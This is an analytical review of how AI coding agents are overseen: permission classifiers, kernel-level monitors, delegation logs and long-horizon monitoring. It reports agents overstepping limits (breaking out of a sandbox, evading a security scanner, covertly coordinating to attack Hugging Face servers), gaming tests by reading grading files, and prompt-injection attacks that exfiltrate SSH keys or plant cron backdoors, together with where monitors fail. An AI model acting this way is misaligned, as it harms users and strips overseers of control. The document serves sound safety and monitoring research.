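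The backup job shows a more serious gap. The user told the agent to copy the records and then delete the originals, so the deletion is authorised. If the copy fails, the error message is in a tool result, so the classifier would probably allow the deletion. Even the simple monitor that read the log would have caught this. Auto mode checks whether the user asked for an action, but a requested action can still do severe damage. It also judges one action at a time, although several individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user never wanted.

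Anthropic later gave the classifier some of the missing facts without restoring full tool results. The classifier now gets the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work (changes the user hasn't yet recorded in the repository). It is also told whether the agent is about to send code to a public or private destination, since the same command can be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public.

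Anthropic added much of this context after Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the rates don't apply to an agent's ordinary mistakes.

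### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

Anthropic published these error rates for the original version in March 2026:

| Test set | Cases | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

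The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted this because a classifier that interrupts one in 12 harmless actions would bring back much of the annoyance that auto mode was meant to remove.

The 17% is about nine missed actions out of only 52, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

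The share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how often agents overreach, which Anthropic doesn't report. If agents overreach in one action in 1,000, then among 100,000 actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. About five blocks in six would be false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a false alarm.

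In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (the pull request). In response, the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the history on the server, and the classifier allowed it. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for later actions too.

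These misses come mainly from an unclear goal rather than lost information, since the classifier had both the command and the user's words. "Clean up the PR" leaves open whether the agent may overwrite history, and the user may never have thought about it.

Anthropic's rule is meant to resolve such cases by treating whatever the user left open as forbidden. By that rule, the classifier misread the request, so these misses are partly cases of wrong translation. But nobody can apply the rule literally, because no request lists every step it needs. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test expects it to run the test, even if they didn't say so. The classifier has to decide how far a request extends, and sensible people could disagree about that. Anthropic doesn't report whether independent reviewers agreed about the 52 actions.

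Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This isn't surprising if the user's intention was never settled. Reading requests more strictly would block more overreach, but also more actions that users took for granted. The agent can avoid this trade-off by asking the user, but asking too often brings back approval fatigue.

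### Compared with people who click "approve"

Anthropic acknowledged that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is much safer than no check, but it may be less safe than carefully reviewing every command. In August, Anthropic published evidence on how carefully people review commands.

By then users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to say no when the question seemed worth their attention. In a quarter of interactive sessions, permission checks were off from the start, so the alternative to auto mode in those sessions was no review.

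The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

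Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

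This is good evidence that people who have to approve one command after another miss obvious dangers, but it is weaker evidence about auto mode, because Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and the commands were plainly dangerous. The misses from March suggest that the classifier was already fairly good at recognising danger and had more trouble judging consent, which such commands hardly test. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose and may have known less about what belonged there. They might have been more careful with a command aimed at their own database. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would have stopped in this setting.

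In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database.

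This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and only from those that the safety systems had flagged. If flagging works differently in the two modes, the percentages could differ even when the risk is the same. They are also not estimates of how often an ordinary session goes wrong.

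Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. The result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to planted instructions.

### Tests by outside researchers

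Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April with 128 prompts they wrote about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each prompt made the user's general aim clear but deliberately left the exact targets unclear. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in a simulated environment that contained both things it was allowed to change and similar things it had to leave alone. The researchers fixed the authorised targets in advance with a mechanical rule based on the owner, ticket number and environment.

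| Actions | Overreaching actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions that changed something | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Branch clean-up only | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |

The first two rows differ because 93 of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Most of the unauthorised branch deletions in this test went through, even though Anthropic had used "clean up old branches" to illustrate what auto mode would block.

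These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work rather than cases built to lie on the boundary. The study also used only one agent model and one run per prompt, and it predates the changes Anthropic announced in August. A language model graded the actions, though it agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of the 50 they both checked.

Even so, the study helps locate the problem. The researchers knew the goal because they had settled which targets were authorised, but the classifier couldn't always work it out. It didn't read the listings that might have shown who owned a branch or a job. Ji and colleagues argue that checking authorisation properly would require reasoning about the state of the environment, so some of these misses probably came from lost information. Auto mode improved results on whole tasks only slightly. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely without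 any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, and most of that gain came from restarting services.

In July, several of the same researchers tested how agents make the choices that auto mode has to judge (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). They ran agents without any approval step and varied only how precisely the user expressed a request. They used 69 kinds of task, again including the deletion of old branches, with 32 versions of each request. When the request named its target exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest targets this fell to 8.6%, because agents usually picked something plausible and went ahead. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect a live or shared system, acting in 64.0% of those runs compared with 65.5% when the consequences were contained.

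Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but how often they asked also depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in another coding tool asked in 1.7%. One model asked about three times as often in its maker's own tool as in a different one. The researchers suspect this is because the maker's tool gives the model an explicit way to ask. When the goal is unclear, having a way to ask could matter more than a better classifier, because a question lets the user decide what they want before the agent acts.

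For some commands, even a clear request isn't enough to judge whether the command is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command that follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. In one project, those instructions delete only the build files, but in another they delete the source code and its history. The request and the command are identical in both projects, so a classifier that reads nothing else can't tell whether running the command would be disastrous.

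To measure this, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command. A classifier that reads only the text must treat both tasks in a pair alike. If it blocks the commands in a fraction b of the pairs, its false-positive rate is b and its false-negative rate is 1 − b, so the two rates add up to 100% however strict the classifier is.

The test used auto mode's rules and two-stage process with a substitute classifier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a non-Anthropic agent, so the results apply more to the design than to the product as sold. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without approval. Auto mode also blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. On a broader benchmark, where the danger is sometimes visible in the text, harm fell from 19.7% of tasks to 14.8%.

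The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to allow it, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. The approver, also a language model, gets a short report of what the command actually did. Without this report, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. When the approver got a model's prediction of the effects instead, harm occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observed effects therefore helped it distinguish harmless tasks from dangerous ones better than predicted effects did.

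Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the benchmark with the twins, which favours Caper somewhat, and they ran each task only once. But the gap is large, and it persisted when they put Caper inside Claude Code with the same agent and approver models as in the auto mode test. Harm in the dangerous tasks then fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. An overseer can also collect the information the approver lacked by recording what happens below the level of the command. For "clean up old branches", such a record would show which branches a command deletes, but the user would still have to say whether they wanted the remote ones deleted.

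## An agent watched from the operating system

An agent's transcript has one entry for each tool call, but a single call can start a script that does many things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker has tampered with an agent's instructions for checking a bibliography. Following the altered instructions, the agent runs a script called `sync_cache.sh` to refresh a cache. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, the files that let someone log in to other computers as that user, and then runs the check the agent expected. Even though nobody has altered the transcript, it shows only the command and that it finished without an error. It doesn't show which files the script read or which host it contacted, because the agent never received that information.

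The same gap affects tools such as Langfuse, which developers use to follow their agents' work. These tools record only the events that the agent's software passes to them. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Warden* that scripts and child processes can therefore act without leaving a trace in those records.

An overseer can get a fuller record from the operating system. To open a file, start another program or contact another computer, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. On Linux, for example, `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program and `connect` opens a network connection. Scripts make these calls just as the agent does, so a recorder in the kernel captures the calls from both. For `sync_cache.sh`, it would show a program called `curl` opening the private key and then connecting to `drop.example.net`.

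### Linking actions to the model's messages

A list of system calls doesn't include the reason for any of them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to supply it by recording the agent's exchanges with its language model at the same time. Their tool, AgentSight, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, so nobody has to change the agent's code. It works as follows:

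1. Capture the messages between the agent and its model. These travel over the internet in encrypted form, so AgentSight reads them on the agent's computer just before encryption or just after decryption.
2. Record system calls by the agent and by every process descended from it, and discard everyone else's.
3. Link the calls to the model's messages using three clues. One is ancestry, meaning that the agent, or something it started, made the call. Another is timing, meaning that the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the message. The third is matching arguments, such as a file name or web address that appears in both.
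4. Give the linked record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. It judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated task, explains its reasoning and gives a confidence score.

Suppose the model's message proposes deleting a branch called `login-fix`. If the agent starts `git` 200 milliseconds later with `login-fix` among its arguments, all three clues agree. Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the clues definitively establish what caused what. A build that the agent starts can keep opening files for ten minutes, long after the time window has closed, and two messages can mention the same file.

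In AgentSight's main test, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed it, reading `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, and sending the file to an outside server as a supposed step in the build. AgentSight merged 521 recorded events into 37. From these, the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task and gave a high attack score. Merging events is an abstraction map, and in this case it preserved the events needed to detect the attack.

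Zheng and colleagues describe two more cases, one in which an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments and another in which six coding agents delayed one another by locking shared files. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no error rates. The main test would have had the same result if the second model had also given high attack scores to harmless builds. If the record includes text from web pages, an attacker could also try to influence the second model through that text. Anthropic kept tool results away from auto mode's classifier mainly for this reason.

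AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three programming tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without. But agents vary a lot from run to run. When Bühler and colleagues timed ten runs of the same task, the standard deviation was between 7% and 85% of the median. In eight of their 12 comparisons, the agent finished sooner with monitoring on, presumably by chance. So AgentSight's slowdown seems small, but three runs are too few to distinguish 2.9% from zero.

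### When the link runs through a file

The ancestry and timing clues both fail if an agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it with cron, the program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer. By then the agent has exited, and the script descends from cron, not from the agent.

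This can happen in ordinary work too. An agent doing the backup job might use cron to schedule the deletion of the originals for three in the morning, when the server is quiet. AgentSight wouldn't record the deletion, because cron's processes don't descend from the agent's.

AgentLoupe, the tool that Bao and colleagues built, labels files and processes with numbers. When the agent sends its model a prompt, a program in the kernel gives that exchange a number. Processes that the agent starts inherit the number, files they write keep it, and any process that later opens such a file picks it up. So when cron reads its schedule, it picks up the number of the exchange in which the agent changed the schedule. In two case studies, the labels made it possible to trace the cron attack back to the user's request, and to link a command in one session to an instruction written to a shared file in an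 earlier session.

Labels can also spread too far. If a labelled process writes to a settings file that half the programs on the computer read, those programs all become connected to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and noting the older label it came into contact with. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. The tool slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

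Cui and colleagues track files and processes by similar rules, but their system does not try to infer what the model intended. A mark means only that a file or process is connected to the agent's work in some way. It does not show that data was transferred, because the system also marks a parent process when a marked child ends.

### Obligations and prohibitions

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues built, runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process. It applies fixed rules and calculations to this record instead of using a second language model. Its checks fall into two groups, obligations and prohibitions.

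An obligation is something a run should do, such as using the guidance that developers supplied. The agent may still do it at any point before the run ends, so an overseer can't know until then that it has failed. A prohibition is something a run must never do, such as reading a private key. A single event breaks it, and the overseer can know at that moment. Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction between liveness (something good eventually happens) and safety (something bad never happens).

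Checking whether an agent follows its guidance doesn't replace checking whether it breaks a prohibition, or vice versa. An agent can ignore its guidance without breaking any prohibition. If an attacker has altered the guidance, the agent can also meet its obligation to follow it while sending away the user's keys.

In the backup job, the agent has an obligation to produce a complete copy and a prohibition on sending the records to an unknown server. The requirement to compare the checksums before deleting an original is also a prohibition, because a single early deletion breaks it. AgentSpy's rules couldn't express this requirement, because each rule tests one system call on its own, and the same deletion is fine once the comparison has succeeded.

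For obligations, AgentSpy reduces a run to the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. This drops the order of events and which process did what, but it makes runs easy to compare. For each of the three kinds of item, AgentSpy turns the counts into proportions p and calculates

similarity(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b),

where the sums cover every item that appears in either run. Two runs of a citation-checking task contacted these hosts:

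| Host | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 |

Both columns add up to 175, so the counts give the same result as the proportions. The similarity is (125 + 15 + 15)/(145 + 30 + 20) = 155/195, or about 0.79. Averaging this with the figures for commands and files gives the similarity of the two runs.

In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because Bühler and colleagues chose the other task whose guidance differed most. The measure also barely changes when a run includes a single bad action. If a run repeated all 175 connections of run 1 and made one more, to an attacker's server, the similarity of their hosts would be 175/177, or 0.99. A prohibition on contacting unlisted hosts would catch that connection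 immediately.

### Nine passed tests and no successful lookup

In the citation-checking task, the agent gets a bibliography that mixes real and made-up references and has to write the titles of the made-up ones to a file. It also gets a folder of guidance, with instructions, reference documents and scripts. According to the guidance, the agent should search Google Scholar and PubMed for each entry, look up each DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in the Crossref register, and validate the result with a script. Bühler and colleagues follow one run by Codex with the model GLM-5.3-flash:

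1. The agent read the main guidance file and listed the 27 entries. Three titles looked suspiciously generic.
2. It inspected these three and found that their DOIs began with prefixes that looked invented, such as 10.1234.
3. It searched Crossref by title instead of by DOI. Real entries matched, but the three suspects got only loose matches.
4. It tried Bing and DuckDuckGo, but couldn't extract any titles from the pages they returned.
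5. It ran the Google Scholar script from the guidance, which failed because a software package was missing.
6. It wrote down the three suspects as fabricated.

The answer was right and the run passed all nine tests, although none of the lookups required by the guidance had succeeded. The agent had instead relied on the odd-looking DOIs and the lack of a good match in Crossref.

The system calls add some detail to this account. One block of code in step 3 is a single action in the transcript, but it connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. The Google Scholar script never contacted any host, so no search took place. Over the whole run, the agent used two of the 14 guidance files, and in two other runs it used only one. The system calls also show that the agent contacted Bing, but Bühler and colleagues needed the transcript to see that it failed to find any titles in the reply.

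Whether the run went wrong depends on what the user wanted. A user who needed the three titles got them, but one who wanted a procedure to trust with the next bibliography has more reason to worry, since a made-up reference with an ordinary-looking DOI might get through. The tests check only the answer, which could be right by luck, so passing them doesn't show that the method was sound. Nobody had settled whether following the guidance was part of the goal.

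### What else happened in runs that passed

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's reports on these combinations and marked a behaviour as present if it occurred in any of the three runs.

| Behaviour | Combinations | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
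| Reading the files used for grading (included in the row above) | 6 | 7% |
| Reaching the result without the supplied guidance | 15 | 17% |

These are shares of combinations, and the rates per run could be as low as a third of these figures. The shares also depend heavily on the model. The researchers found unrelated activity in 11 of 27 combinations with DeepSeek-v4-flash, including all six cases of reading the grading files, but in only two of 40 with GPT-5.6-terra. In two combinations, DeepSeek-v4-flash ran the reference solution that came with the task instead of solving it.

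Some of the unrelated activity is debatable, such as the DuckDuckGo search in the citation example, which looks like a sensible way to check a reference even though nobody asked for it. The two researchers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, which shows that they applied the same definition consistently, but a user might not share that definition. Reading the grading files is more clearly a problem. On a task about financial reports, the agent read the tests before it wrote its answer, so its pass is weak evidence that it could have done the task without them.

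In a separate test with malicious scripts planted in the guidance, AgentSpy's rules for prohibitions caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out, but missed every attack that installed a backdoor. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

### On whose authority an agent acted

Suppose many employees share one agent, and an auditor finds that it posted a confidential summary to a chat channel. The audit log probably contains the agent's account, the action and the time, but it may not show whose request led to the post. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) use "delegation" to mean the authority that a user or service grants to an agent. They argue that ordinary logs can't, in general, show which delegation an action belongs to.

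In one example, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary to Slack and writes a report, all within a short time. Each action has its own trace, an identifier that monitoring tools give to a chain of connected requests. The log is compatible with one task, two tasks or five, depending on whether the actions are grouped by time, by tool or by trace.

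The general proof is short. Take any log with at least two events that records everything about them except the delegation. Now divide the events between two delegations in two different ways. The log is the same for both divisions, so this is a case of lost information. (Mishra and Sharad also give a six-event example in which grouping by trace and grouping by tool are supposed to disagree. Both actually pick out the same three events, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.)

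The proof assumes that every division is possible, but in practice other facts often rule some out. If the agent had only one request that day, that request can't be confused with another. The problem becomes serious when requests overlap or when an agent hands parts of its work to other agents.

AgentSight's links don't solve it either. They show which program started which, but one person's request can lead to several unconnected processes, and one process can serve several people. To answer the auditor's question, the company needs an additional record, made at the time of the action. Mishra and Sharad propose sending the agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program that adds the following to each entry:

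- an identifier for the delegation under which the agent is acting
- the person or service that granted it, whose identity the gateway has verified
- for a sub-agent, a link to the delegation from which its own authority comes

The gateway has to create the identifiers itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise attribute its actions to somebody else. If the delegation is unknown, the gateway records that, so that an auditor can distinguish an unauthorised action from a gap in the log. A session number wouldn't be enough, since retries can spread one delegation over several sessions and sub-agents start sessions of their own.

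In a small test, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. On simulated logs of agents working on several things in parallel, grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. The proposed record recovers all of them by construction, provided the events pass through the gateway. The simulation therefore measures how poorly grouping by trace performs, but it doesn't test how well a company would manage to keep the proposed record.

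The gateway would have recorded the agent's call to `sync_cache.sh` and the user it was working for, but not the upload, because the script contacted the attacker's server directly. A kernel record would have shown the upload, but not which user the agent was working for. Even a complete record of delegations doesn't establish what anyone wanted. If a planted instruction makes the agent share a file, the record correctly attributes this to the user whose task was running, but that user may know nothing about it.

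Current standards don't provide for such records. In a review of them, *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found that in MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it. They also found no protocol in use that can prove which person authorised an action after three or four hand-offs between agents. The US standards institute NIST has begun to work on this. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would examine how to trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated its permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Otsuka and colleagues note that the outline doesn't yet include implementation guidance.

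### More complete records, less about purpose

System calls show an overseer more about what happened than the transcript does, but less about why. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system designed around agents, describes calls such as `open`, `write` and `connect` as neutral in isolation. For example, adding a line to cron's schedule is what a user wants after asking for nightly backups, but otherwise it may be an attack. AgentSpy missed the backdoors for a similar reason. The script added an attacker's server to the list of places where a code repository can send its contents. Adding to that list is normal in some tasks, and the agent never sent anything to the server during the test.

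Bühler and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its machine, but it uploaded the data to a public website without permission because its browser tool could cite only material with a web address. System calls would reveal the upload, and a rule about unlisted hosts would raise an alert, but neither would reveal the agent's reason, which the developers need to know to fix the tool instead of just blocking the website. The transcript may not contain the reason either, since some companies return their models' reasoning only in encrypted form. In their own study, Bühler and colleagues went back to the transcript whenever they couldn't tell from AgentSpy's report what the agent was trying to do.

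Lower-level records are also complete only for the machine they come from. If a script deletes remote branches through encrypted web requests, the system calls show a connection to the server but not which branches it deleted.

Even one machine makes so many system calls that a recorder has to leave some out. AgentSpy omits most calls that act on a file the program has already opened, including those that write to it. In the backup job, a complete copy and a truncated one could therefore produce the same summary. An unfiltered log would include the failed write among a great many successful ones, but a checksum from a separate program would show in one line whether the copy was complete.

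## Agents that run for days and are judged by their whole record

In July 2026 OpenAI reported problems with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing limited, monitored use of it within the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the kind of incident that led the company to suspend this access.

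In one incident, an agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest rules, which ask entrants to submit to a public GitHub repository. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the idea and used it in their own submissions.

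In another incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to recover those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it took a series of steps to get around it. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner.

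### What the actions are for

Rules that test each action separately can't ensure that the backup agent compares checksums before it deletes the originals. An overseer can fix this case with a rule about the order of the two actions. But a run of 1,000 actions contains 499,500 pairs, and nobody can list in advance which pairs matter, let alone which longer sequences.

OpenAI's approach is to keep checking whether each action is allowed, but also to judge what outcome the whole sequence is working towards. The outcome is harder to judge because the monitor has to do so before the run is over, when the same actions may fit both a harmless purpose and a harmful one. For example, an agent that looks through other people's submissions may be checking the required format or looking for something to copy. The purpose will probably become clear if the monitor waits, but it may then be too late to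 prevent any harm.

OpenAI's monitor checks the record of a session as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long sessions because there are more chances for one to occur. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode. If a monitor with that rate per review checked a session 1,000 times, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower, because successive reviews read much of the same record and their errors wouldn't be independent. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious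 and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. A user who returns to a paused session also has hours of work to review before deciding whether to resume it, and may be tempted to skip the review.

Some breaches may have been unintentional. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it compliant for longer. An agent that has forgotten a constraint can take the same actions as one that is working around it. The monitor should stop both, but the developers need to know which it was, because better memory won't help with an agent that remembers the constraint and ignores it.

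### Replaying the failures

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it used, what share of the bad actions the monitor caught, or how often it paused harmless work. If the set was small, even a perfect result would leave a lot of uncertainty, since a monitor that caught ten out of ten bad actions could still have a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

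A replayed run also won't necessarily repeat the original misaligned action, which OpenAI attributes to randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Only replays in which the model misbehaves test whether the monitor can catch a failure, and these are only some of an already small set. The set contains only failures that OpenAI noticed the first time. OpenAI also used observed failures to develop its new evaluations, so the safeguards may do better on these cases than on unfamiliar ones.

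It's also debatable whether all the misses were minor. In one, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but which timed out. These misses look minor mainly because neither attempt succeeded. An overseer who wants to predict how well the monitor will perform should probably grade the attempt rather than the result.

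OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent that works for days can produce more text than a language model can read at once. Anthropic faced a similar problem after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the pattern over many requests.

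Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe Anthropic's solution:

1. A language model summarises each interaction separately. The input can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read), including screenshots, and the summary to a few hundred. It has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent and any outcomes in the real world.
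2. The model then reads up to several hundred of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites interactions that illustrate its claims.
3. The model also assigns a harm tier, following written guidance with examples, and the system uses the tier to decide which reports people should see.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others before anyone acts on it.

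The instructions also tell the model to flag anything plainly harmful that the guidance doesn't mention. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which the guidance didn't list. A classifier trained on known kinds of harm might have missed them.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. These are good scores for a model from 2024, but a report may draw on 300 summaries, and at that completeness rate about six would leave out something important. The reports were harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences, though Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice. However, reviewers opened the originals only when a report already looked suspicious, so they would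 rarely catch a report that looked harmless because a summary had left something out.

An invented example shows how that can happen. An agent works for a shop over several days:

| | What the full record contains | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user asks the agent to load 3,200 customer addresses into a test database, and mentions that these customers have opted out of email | Loaded customer addresses into a test database |
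| Wednesday | The user asks the agent to send the newsletter to all customers, and the agent includes the test database | Sent the newsletter to all customers, as requested |
| Whole week | | Routine marketing work, no sign of harm |

The remark about opting out was a minor detail on Monday, so a summariser given only that day's interaction had no particular reason to keep it. By Wednesday, the remark determined whether the agent had done something wrong. Both summaries are accurate, but they would be the same if the user had never made the remark, so the overseer can't use them to check whether the agent respected the customers' choice. The full record still contains the answer, but nothing in the report would prompt anyone to look there.

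The information is lost because the first level has to decide what matters before anyone knows what will happen later. A possible remedy is to give each summary a field that lists every constraint the user mentions, and to pass that field on to all later summarisers. This would preserve the remark about email, but not the kind of detail that nobody had thought to ask for, such as a file that the agent renamed on Monday and overwrote on Wednesday.

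### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

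The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI can attack software. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these later took part in the attack.

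The investigators had two main sources: a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

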